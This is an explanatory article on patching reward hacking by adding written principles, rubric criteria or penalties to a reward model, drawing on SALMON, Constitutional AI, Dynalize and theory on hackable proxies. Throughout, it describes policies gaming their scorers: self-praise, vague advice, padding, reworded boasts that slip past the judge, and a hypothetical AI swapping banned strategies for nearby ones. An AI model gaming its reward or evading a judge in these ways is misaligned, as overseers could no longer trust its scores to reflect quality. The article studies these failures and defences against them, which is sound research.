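# Patching reward hacking by editing the written principles given to a reward model

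## How written principles enter the reward, and what reward hacking is

Developers improve language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a second model scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more frequent. The score only approximates quality, so long training tends to produce responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Some scoring models read written principles along with the response. A developer using one of these models who notices a way to score well without being good (an exploit) can write a plain-language rule against it (a patch) and continue training without new data or a new scoring model.

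The idea goes back at least to *SALMON*, in which Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that the model they were training often praised its own answers. Their scoring model tended to rate a boastful answer above a plain one. It took its principles as text, so they added one along the lines of "The AI should avoid commenting its own response" and kept the same scoring model.

### The training loop

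The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it writes a response $y$ by sampling one fragment of text at a time, so the same prompt can give different responses. A reward model takes the prompt and response and outputs a number $r(x, y)$, the reward. After each batch of responses, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely.

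The usual reward model gets its scores from human comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that described OpenAI's InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every ranking broke down into pairs of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links such pairs to scores:

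$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers either response. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance for the leader, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\big].$$

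This loss depends only on differences in score, not on people's reasons for a choice. If the contractors mostly preferred longer responses, a reward model can fit their choices by scoring length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases among the surface features that these models overfit. This kind of scorer is called a preference reward model, and it takes no written rules as input.

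Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses unlike any in the comparison data, where the scores deserve less trust. InstructGPT's developers therefore charged the policy for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The quantity to maximise became

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm is zero when the policy $\pi$ gives the response the same probability as the starting model did, and it grows as the policy comes to favour that response. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is why it is called a "KL penalty". It reduces the reward for an honest improvement at the same rate as for an exploit. Some recent runs omit the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out, but it trains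 on mathematics, where a program checks the answers and there is no learned scorer to exploit.

Many recent experiments with written rules use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO needs an extra network, often as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO estimates it from a group of responses instead. The policy writes $G$ responses to one prompt, and each gets an advantage, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines as

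$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A response with a reward of 0.8 therefore becomes more likely if its group averages 0.6, and less likely if its group averages 0.9. A patch to the principles also affects training through this comparison, which can make the patch fail.

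When a policy starts to exploit a preference reward model, the standard repair is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, fit a new reward model to them, and train a new policy. The InstructGPT paper describes its steps as a cycle that can run continuously. Editing a written rule is an attempt to avoid most of that work.

### Where written text can act

Principles can enter this loop at four points, and what an edit costs depends on the point.

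Constitutional AI is the best-known method built on written principles. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model criticises and revises its own responses using those principles, and the revisions serve as examples for training the starting policy. In the reinforcement learning stage, the principles guide only the labelling of training pairs. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, showed a language model a prompt, two responses and one principle, asked which response was better by that principle, and used its answers as labels. They then trained an ordinary preference model on 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons about harmlessness, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. During reinforcement learning, that preference model received only the prompt and the response, so rewriting a principle at that stage would not have changed any score.

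Bai and colleagues ran into an exploit. Policies that they trained for too long became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or padded their replies with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". As one remedy, the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory responses. Behaviour seemed to improve, though they report this only as a qualitative impression. This was already a patch in plain language, but it could affect the policy only after they had made new labels and trained a new preference model. Each principle also decided only a fraction of the labels, because the researchers drew one of 16 at random for each comparison. A seventeenth, drawn as often as the others, would have decided about 10,750 of the 182,831 labels, or 6%. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) follows the same route, training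 a separate "trait preference model" from a constitution written against particular problematic traits.

The principles can instead be part of the scorer's input. The reward is then $r(x, y, P)$, where $P$ is a list of principles, and a change to $P$ changes the scores immediately. SALMON's scorer, which its developers called an instructable reward model, works this way. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a later one, which takes a principle and a set of candidate responses and returns its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. For an edit to work, the model has to follow principles that were not in its training data, so developers train these models on varied principles. The data for *RLBFF* (2025) contain about 33,000 principles, 1,414 of them distinct. Some are negated, such as "avoidance of repetition", which is useful here because most patches are prohibitions. How far a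 new sentence in $P$ moves the score depends on the model, so a developer has to measure it.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with an explicit weight. A judge (a language model prompted for the task) decides whether the response meets each criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a rubric, which usually belongs to one prompt, from a constitution, a set of principles that applies to every prompt. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call a criterion atomic when it reduces to a yes-or-no question, and most rubrics for training use criteria of this kind. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and sort them into four weighted categories, Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) and Pitfall (0.9).

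The distinction between a rubric and a principle in the scorer's input can blur. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read all the criteria together and return a single grade from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, and they note that fixed weights can be brittle. But such a judge is in effect computing $r(x, y, P)$, and a developer who adds a criterion no longer knows how much weight it carries.

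Written rules can also correct a preference reward model that cannot read them. A separate judge reads the rules, and the training code subtracts something from the score for each one that the response breaks. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, whose method, Dynalize, writes such rules while the policy trains, use the reward

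$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x, y).$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour that rule $j$ forbids and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, which they set to 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two responses have equal scores, subtracting 0.5 from one lowers its modelled chance of being preferred from 50% to 38%. An exploit that adds more than 0.5 to the preference model's score still increases the total reward after a single penalty of this size.

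Of these arrangements, only Constitutional AI, where the principles guide labelling, requires the developer to retrain the scorer after an edit. Edits to principles in the input, rubric criteria or penalties take effect with the next batch of responses. The policy still has to unlearn the exploit under the edited reward. The developer also has to pay for the judge, which reads every training response in a rubric or penalty scheme.

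### What a new criterion does to the score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the rubric reward in a form that covers both requirements and prohibitions. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, positive for something a good response does and negative for something it avoids, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the response and 0 otherwise:

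$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response's score, which lies between 0 and 1, is the total weight of the positive criteria it meets and the negative criteria it avoids, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfall criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), which gives the same score.

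Suppose a rubric has 10 points, all for positive criteria. A response that uses an exploit scores 8/10, or 0.8, and a clean response scores 7/10, or 0.7, so training favours the exploit. The developer then adds a negative criterion of weight 2 that describes the exploit, which raises the total to 12. The exploiting response gets nothing from the new criterion and scores 8/12, or 0.67. The clean response gets 2 points for avoiding the exploit and scores 9/12, or 0.75, so training now favours the clean response.

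For a general weight $m$, the exploiting response scores $8/(10+m)$ and the clean one scores $(7+m)/(10+m)$, so the clean response wins only if $m$ exceeds 1, the exploit's original lead. At exactly 1, the two tie at 8/11. A patch therefore has to outweigh what the exploit gains, and a developer who picks weights by category may set the weight too low. On the scale of Gunjal and colleagues, an exploit that wins credit for one extra Essential criterion gains 1.0 and a Pitfall rule against it subtracts 0.9, so the exploit still gains 0.1.

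This arithmetic assumes that the judge always recognises the exploit. Suppose instead that it misses the exploit in a fraction $q$ of cases but never flags a clean response. With a weight of 2, the hacked response then averages $(8 + 2q)/12$ against 9/12, so it scores lower only while $q$ is below one half. A heavier weight would tolerate more misses, but it would also make false flags more harmful, because a clean response that is wrongly flagged loses as many points as a hacked one that is caught, which is 2 points here.

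Because GRPO compares responses within a group, a patch's effect also depends on how common the exploit has already become. Suppose a group has 16 responses, the penalty is 0.5, and advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, as in Baldo and colleagues' work. If 12 of the 16 responses use the exploit, the group's mean reward drops by 0.375, so the advantage of each hacked response falls by 0.125 and the advantage of each clean one rises by 0.375. If all 16 use it, every reward and the mean drop by 0.5, so no advantage changes and the penalty puts no pressure on the policy. When the policy produces the exploit 99% of the time, only about 15% of such groups contain a clean response. The same cancellation happens with a rubric criterion that every response in the group fails. This is a reason to catch an exploit early, in addition to limiting the damage it does in the meantime.

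### Reward hacking, and two faults behind it

Reward hacking occurs when the reward goes up while the quality it stands for stays flat or goes down. Baldo and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues use the term this way, and a formal theory deals with which rewards allow it. Real improvement also raises the reward, so researchers need some measure of quality that the policy is not training on. Baldo and colleagues used external benchmarks and treated a falling benchmark score as the sign of hacking if the reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models from different developers as reference judges, which regraded the same responses on the same rubrics and supplied no training reward. They treat this panel as a better reference than the training judge but not as the truth, which seems right because language models may share blind spots.

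An exploit can be a pattern across many responses, even if each response is acceptable on its own. Baldo and colleagues give the example of beginning a reply with "Okay", which is harmless once but a problem when a policy does it in most of its replies. This is hard to fix with written rules because a judge that reads one response at a time cannot see how often a phrase appears in others. To make the opening less frequent, the rule has to penalize it in individual replies, where it is harmless.

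A rubric can reward a bad response because the judge misapplies the rules, which Mahmoud and colleagues call verifier failure. For example, a criterion might ask for two things and the judge might give credit for only one. They isolated these errors by holding the rubric fixed and comparing the training judge with the reference judges. The rules can also leave something out, so that a judge applies every one of them correctly and still prefers the worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues called these omissions rubric-design limitations. To find them, they compared strong judges that had the rubric with strong judges that graded overall quality without it.

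It is easy to leave things out of a rubric. In a sample of 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on the response being correct or leaving something out. Their explanation is that a rubric writer can list what a good answer should include, but can hardly list all the ways an answer might be bloated, off the point or subtly false. The ten-point rubric in the example above, which had no prohibitions until the patch, is slightly more extreme than a typical rubric.

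Misapplied rules and missing rules need different repairs. A stronger judge misapplies rules less often, and clearer wording may also help, but a stronger judge does not supply a missing rule. A new rule can fill that gap if the judge can apply it. A judge that already misapplies the existing rules may misapply the new one too.

SALMON's self-praise came partly from scorer error and partly from a gap in the principles. The principles already required helpful answers, but a boast was enough to make the scorer misapply them, and no principle mentioned boasting. The added sentence filled that gap by forbidding boasts, but it did not make the scorer any better at telling helpful answers from ones that merely sound helpful. A policy could still exploit that weakness in ways the sentence does not cover.

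## Theory: what adding a rule to an imperfect reward can achieve

A rule against boasting takes away the reward for boasting. The policy then shifts toward whichever of its other responses score highest, and these can be worse for users than the boastful ones, even if the rule works exactly as written.

### Three responses and two penalties

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in only three ways, and each rule subtracts 1 from the reward when the judge detects the behaviour that rule forbids.

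| Response | Quality | Reward with no rules | Reward with a rule against self-praise | Reward with rules against both exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Self-praise | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Vague advice | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With no rules, training favours self-praise and quality settles at 0.7. Adding a rule against self-praise makes vague advice the highest-scoring response, and quality drops to 0.5. Adding a second rule, against vague advice, makes the plain answer score highest, and quality rises to 1.0. A developer would therefore conclude that patching backfires if they stopped after the first rule, but that it works if they added the second.

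Now suppose the policy rewords its self-praise so that the judge catches it only half the time. The average penalty is then 0.5 and the average reward is 1.1, so self-praise again earns more than the plain answer, which earns 1.0. At a detection rate of $d$, self-praise earns $1.6 - d$ on average, so the rule works only if the judge catches more than 60% of it.

If the judge also flags plain answers at a rate $f$, a penalty of size $m$ works only when

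$$d - f > \frac{0.6}{m}.$$

An average detection rate can also overstate how well the judge works. If the judge misses the same wordings every time, those wordings receive the full 1.6, training makes them more common, and the detection rate falls.

A flat penalty is very effective when detection is near-perfect. In the coding testbed of *Countdown-Code* (2026), a policy can cheat only by editing a file, which a simple file comparison catches. Honest solutions earned 1 and cheating earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the penalty. Cheating stayed near zero throughout training. A written rule against boasting depends on a judge's reading, because no file comparison can detect boasting.

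### Why no list of rules comes with a guarantee

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy reward could ever make behaviour worse. They write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, and call a proxy hackable with respect to the true reward if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

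In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement and is a loss.

An incomplete proxy can pass this test. In one of their examples, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic fails, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, omissions are harmless as long as everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included.

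But the robot has only eight possible plans. A language model can give its responses any probabilities, which makes the test much harder to pass. In the last column of the table, the two rules have put all three responses in the right order, yet the reward is still hackable. A policy that always praises itself earns 0.6 and has a quality of 0.7. A policy that gives the plain answer 35% of the time and vague advice otherwise earns more, 0.61, but has a lower quality, 0.675.

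Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general case. A policy's average reward, whether proxy or true, is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. Policies with equal proxy reward therefore lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with equal true reward. Unless the two families of surfaces are parallel, some small change to the policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This argument applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all its slight variations. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

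Considering only policies that already score well, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help because both sets still include slight variations. Unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward do exist for finite sets of policies, provided the policies differ in more than one direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to the original theorem.

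Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking means limiting the available policies or limiting the optimisation, unless developers give up optimising rewards altogether.

The theorem implies that adding rules can't guarantee an end to reward hacking. However many rules are added, if the resulting reward still ranks policies differently from the true one, some change to the policy will raise the reward and lower quality. In the example, penalties of 0.9 instead of 1 would make the reward exactly equal to quality, but nobody who writes rules knows quality that precisely.

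The theorem does not imply that a particular patch will fail. It applies both to the table's first reward column, where the best-scoring response is a boast, and to its last, where the best-scoring response is the right one. It also does not establish whether training will reach the policies that the reward misranks, or how much quality would be lost if it did. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem is not a reason to prefer retraining to patching either, since they consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable too.

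### How much optimisation a reward can bear

Limiting the optimisation was already standard practice, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured why it matters. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

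$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond that point makes the policy worse. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from the start, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

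Retraining on more preference data moves the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$ for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Their law covers only what a scorer learns from comparisons, so it leaves open how much further a written rule could move the limit.

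### The nearest unblocked strategy

An older argument predicts that a patched policy will move to a similar option that the patch doesn't cover. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers build an AI to make people happy. When it plans to give people heroin, they add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They ban all psychoactive drugs, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer them, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. This happens because whatever made the banned option score well usually makes similar options score well too. Eventually the AI behaves, until it becomes capable enough to find options that nobody had thought to ban.

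Yudkowsky lists three conditions for this: the system searches for whatever satisfies some criterion, the space of options is too rich to check exhaustively, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. A designer who bans the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square does the same job, but nobody can check all the ways to flatter a reader. Yudkowsky recommends listing permitted strategies rather than forbidden ones. In the three-response example, the nearest unblocked option is the reworded boast.

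In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) grant that a designer can usually patch a failure once it is identified, but they object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They derive a lower bound on the information about the designer's preferences that a reward must contain for a highly capable agent to maximise it safely, and argue that this amount is prohibitive in complex environments. However, the bound counts everything the reward model encodes about those preferences, and a model that has learned from a great deal of human text may encode far more than its written rules contain. They also assume that the agent knows its environment and finds the best option in it. When they limit the optimisation in their model, an imperfect reward can become useful again.

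Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar conclusion with an economic model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities and neglects those that don't affect its evaluation. Their equations imply that rewarding one more quality draws effort away from all the rest, including those that no rule covers yet. It is doubtful that a language model has a fixed amount of effort to divide, but this result is still a reason to check other qualities after every patch.

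### Replies to the argument

In a comment on the Arbital article, Paul Christiano thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Developers have since built rewards of that form, including Baldo and colleagues' Dynalize. But they train a policy against such a reward for a limited number of steps, which is much weaker than the exhaustive search in Yudkowsky's story.

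Alex Turner made the more general point that reward strengthens behaviour that has occurred in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay about the family of algorithms that includes PPO. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume that the learner tries everything, which real learners do not do. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) starts from the same premise, that a policy can learn an exploit only if it samples the exploit and the judge rewards it. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses. If the policy uses an exploit once in a million responses, and that rate does not change, the exploit has only about a 7% chance of occurring during the run.

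This reply is good for exploits far from what the policy already does. It is much weaker for close variants of an exploit already in use, because a policy that boasts in most of its responses will produce many differently worded boasts. Limited sampling is therefore a separate reason to expect the policy to adopt the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the unblocked strategy it is most likely to produce.

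A rule can also cover more than the case that prompted it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, learns not to break white vases, and then breaks a blue one. The suggested remedy is to have the system infer what its patches have in common. A language model that reads "do not break vases" doesn't need a separate rule for each colour. But the judge still has to recognise every case the rule is meant to cover, and below the break-even rate a broad rule fails just as a narrow one does.

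Theory also gives some support for repairing a reward repeatedly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy without limit drives the true value arbitrarily low. In the same model, a designer who can update the proxy during optimisation can do better.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a version of this with learned corrections instead of written rules. Their method trains a policy, collects preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, corrects the reward where it conflicts with those preferences, and repeats. Under strong assumptions, including error-free preferences, they prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference. The proof does not limit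 how many rounds this takes. The method matched or beat every alternative in four simulated control problems, but in one of them, glucose monitoring, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

A developer cannot fix every error in a reward, and some matter far more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

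$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the highest-scoring 10% of the original responses make up 63% of the output, and the lowest-scoring half make up less than 1%.

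Mistakes among low-scoring responses therefore hardly matter. If quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward matches it except that it ranks the best 40% of responses in reverse order, quality approaches 0.6 as optimisation gets stronger. If the worst 40% are reversed instead, quality still approaches 1.0. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking just the top 10% correctly brings a policy close to the best possible result at moderate KL, even if the reward misgrades the rest.

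A patch against an exploit corrects the reward where errors do the most damage, because exploits score highly. A rule against a fault that already scores badly changes very little. Each patch can also change which errors matter. For example, vague advice was a lesser problem while self-praise outscored it, but became the main problem after the first rule.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by refining rubrics before training. They showed GPT-4.1 two responses to a prompt and had it turn the differences into new or reworded criteria. In the version that repeated this step, each round used the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics and measured how often its answers beat those of the stronger Qwen3-8B.

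| Rubrics | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement with the judge on pairs of strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined on one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one pair of great responses | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four pairs of great responses | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined on four pairs of great, diverse responses | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

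In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained on the repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics also got worse, but much later. This fits Gao and colleagues' account, in which a better reward delays the peak. Even the best rubrics agreed with the judge on fewer than half of the pairs of strong responses, partly because ties counted as errors.

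GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may favour the refined versions. However, scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts. The experiment is only indirect evidence about patching, because GPT-4.1 did not write the rubrics in response to an exploit, and only 6.6% of the refinements in the health data introduced penalties or prohibitions. More than twice as many added requirements to state something explicitly.

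## Tests on fixed responses: whether reward models obey a newly added principle

Before training any policy, researchers can measure how much a new principle changes a reward model's scores by scoring existing responses with and without the principle. Sun and colleagues ran this test on the reward model they built for SALMON, using an exploit that had appeared in their own training runs.

### How SALMON's scorer learned to read principles

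Ordinary preference data can't teach a reward model to follow principles, because the preferred response stays the same whatever the principles are. Sun and colleagues therefore built data in which the preferred response depends on the principle. They took about 9,800 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and had a language model write two responses to each. The same model then judged each pair by one principle at a time, answering A or B. The difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers was the pair's preference score for that principle. Language models often favour a response because of its position, so the researchers scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

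They used ten principles, with names such as Concise, Ethical and Specific, and wrote a negated version of each. The negated version of Ethical tells the AI to "avoid producing content that is free from offensive, discriminatory, or harmful material". To build a training example, they drew a few principles at random, negated some of them, and labelled the pair according to the principle on which the two responses differed most. Their own worked example has three principles:

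| Principle shown to the scorer | Response A | Response B | Which response it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A, by 1 |
| Ethical, negated | 3 | 5 | A, by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A, by 1 |

The numbers measure how well each response meets the original principle. B scores 2 points higher on Ethical, so the negated principle favours A by 2 points, and that gap decides the label. Without the negation, the same gap would have made B the preferred response, even though A is more concise and more specific. The same two responses can therefore appear in the data with opposite labels, and only the text of the principles differs.

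Negation matters for patching because all ten original principles describe virtues, and a good response tends to have most of them. A scorer trained only on those principles could do well by rewarding general quality and ignoring the principles themselves. It would also have no training on instructions that count a feature against a response. Sun and colleagues say that the negated principles made the scorer understand prohibitions, but they give no figures for a scorer trained without them.

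The labelling rule also affects how much a patch can achieve. Suppose one response leads by 2 on each of two principles and trails by 3 on a third. Adding up the gaps would favour that response by 1, but the largest-gap rule favours the other. A scorer that has learned this rule should let one flagrant violation outweigh several mild advantages, which is what a developer wants from a patch, but the rule doesn't help when the violation is hard to spot.

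Before training the scorer on machine labels, the researchers trained it on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and another 160,000 comparisons from Stanford's. They kept a copy from that stage, which is an ordinary preference reward model and a useful baseline.

The reinforcement learning stage used a different list of 14 principles and drew three at random for each prompt. The sampling favored the reasoning principle for reasoning questions and the ethical principle for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Patches had their own place in the scorer's input, ahead of the three sampled principles, so they were not subject to the random draw.

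### Three exploits and the principles against them

In preliminary runs, the policy raised its score in three ways. It gave general advice instead of concrete solutions, praised its own answers, and added teaching that nobody had asked for, such as a similar worked example after solving a maths problem. Sun and colleagues noticed these behaviours by reading the outputs and wrote one additional principle against each.

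Two of the exploits may have come from differences between the researchers' two lists of principles. The list used to train the scorer included Concise and Specific, but the list used to train the policy had neither. The policy's list did include Comprehensive, which calls for extensive detail, and Educational and Engaging, which calls for responses that "educate". Without a principle requiring brevity, unrequested teaching came close to following the list as written. Two of the three patches therefore partly restored requirements missing from the policy's list. If that explanation is right, putting the two old principles back might have worked as well as writing new ones, but the researchers did not try it.

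No principle on either list asked for self-praise, and this is the exploit that the researchers tested directly.

### The self-praise test

The test used pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, in which people had marked one response as better. Sun and colleagues added a short passage of praise, beginning "This response perfectly engages with the instruction", and measured how often each scorer still scored the better response higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

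| Scorer | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with praise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model, no principles | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| SALMON scorer, safety principles | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| SALMON scorer, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON scorer, principles against the exploits | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |
| The language model that labelled the data, asked which response is more helpful | 68.4% | 44.2% | 20.0% |

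The scorer did far worse than guessing with helpfulness principles once the praise was in place, but it was right 89.8% of the time with principles against the exploits. The researchers changed only the text in the scorer's input.

They do not state which response in each pair received the praise, but it was almost certainly the worse one. Adding praise to both responses would have made little difference to accuracy. If only the better response had received it, the 17.3% accuracy would mean that the scorer penalized praise under the helpfulness principles. A principle against praise should then have lowered accuracy further, but accuracy rose by more than 70 points.

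The patched scorer was more accurate with the praise than without it, because the praise revealed which response was worse. A scorer that only penalised praise would have scored 100%. The 89.8% therefore measures how reliably the patched scorer penalises one passage, and does not show that the patch made it a better judge of helpfulness.

If the gap in score between the better and the worse response is normally distributed across pairs, the fall in accuracy from 72.1% to 17.3% under the helpfulness principles means that the praise raised a response's score by roughly 1.5 standard deviations of that gap. Under the patch, the rise from 69.8% to 89.8% means that the praise lowered the score by roughly 0.75 standard deviations. On the same assumption, attaching the praise to the better response would have reduced the patched scorer's accuracy to about 41%, so a better answer that ended in a boast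 would usually have lost to a worse answer that didn't.

That is acceptable if the policy can just stop boasting. But the principle in the test is that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response, which covers more than boasts. Another of the 14 principles is that the AI should disclose its limitations and the extent of its knowledge, and a disclosure such as "I am not certain of the second date" is also a comment on the response. The test contained no responses with such caveats, so it could not show whether the patch penalises honest caveats as well as self-praise.

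The ordinary preference model was much less sensitive to the praise. Its accuracy fell only to 56.3%, which by the same calculation makes the praise worth about 0.4 standard deviations. Training the scorer to read principles therefore seems to have worsened the weakness that the patch repaired, probably for two reasons. The model that labelled the data had the same weakness, with an accuracy of 20.0%, and its labels may have passed it on. The praise also calls the response helpful, natural, accurate, safe, detailed and specific, which closely matches the wording of the principles, so a scorer looking for signs that a response meets them may count the praise as evidence.

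On ordinary helpfulness pairs, accuracy dropped slightly, from 72.1% to 69.8%. This drop may not show the effect of adding a rule. The description of the patched scorer mentions only principles against the exploits, so the helpfulness principles may have been missing from its input. In that case, the comparison is between two different lists of principles, and the 69.8% mostly reflects a general ability to judge quality that doesn't depend on the principles supplied. The scorer's accuracy on harmlessness pairs was slightly higher with the patch than with the helpfulness principles.

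The largest gap in the test is that every altered response contained the same passage. Sun and colleagues did not reword it, place it in the middle of an answer or replace it with subtler flattery. They also did not run similar tests for general advice or unrequested teaching. Those tests would have been harder because neither behavior can be identified from a single sentence. To distinguish a broad answer from an evasive one, a judge must take into account what the user wanted.

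### What SALMON's trained policies add

Sun and colleagues also used the patches in training and call them "markedly effective". They do not report how often the three behaviours occurred before and after, and did not train a second policy without the patches. During reinforcement learning, the trained model, Dromedary-2, improved from 6.91 to 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark graded by GPT-4. That gain reflects the whole training stage, which also included the 14 ordinary principles and a bonus for answering in the user's language.

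The training code also adjusted rewards for length, which makes the patch's effect harder to isolate. On general questions, it added up to 5 points for a response of the maximum length, which encouraged padding. On reasoning questions, it subtracted up to 2 points for length. Extra worked examples make a maths solution longer, so this penalty discouraged unrequested teaching at the same time as the patch did. The researchers also found that their best policies usually came after only 100 to 200 training steps, and stopping early limits reward hacking with or without a patch.

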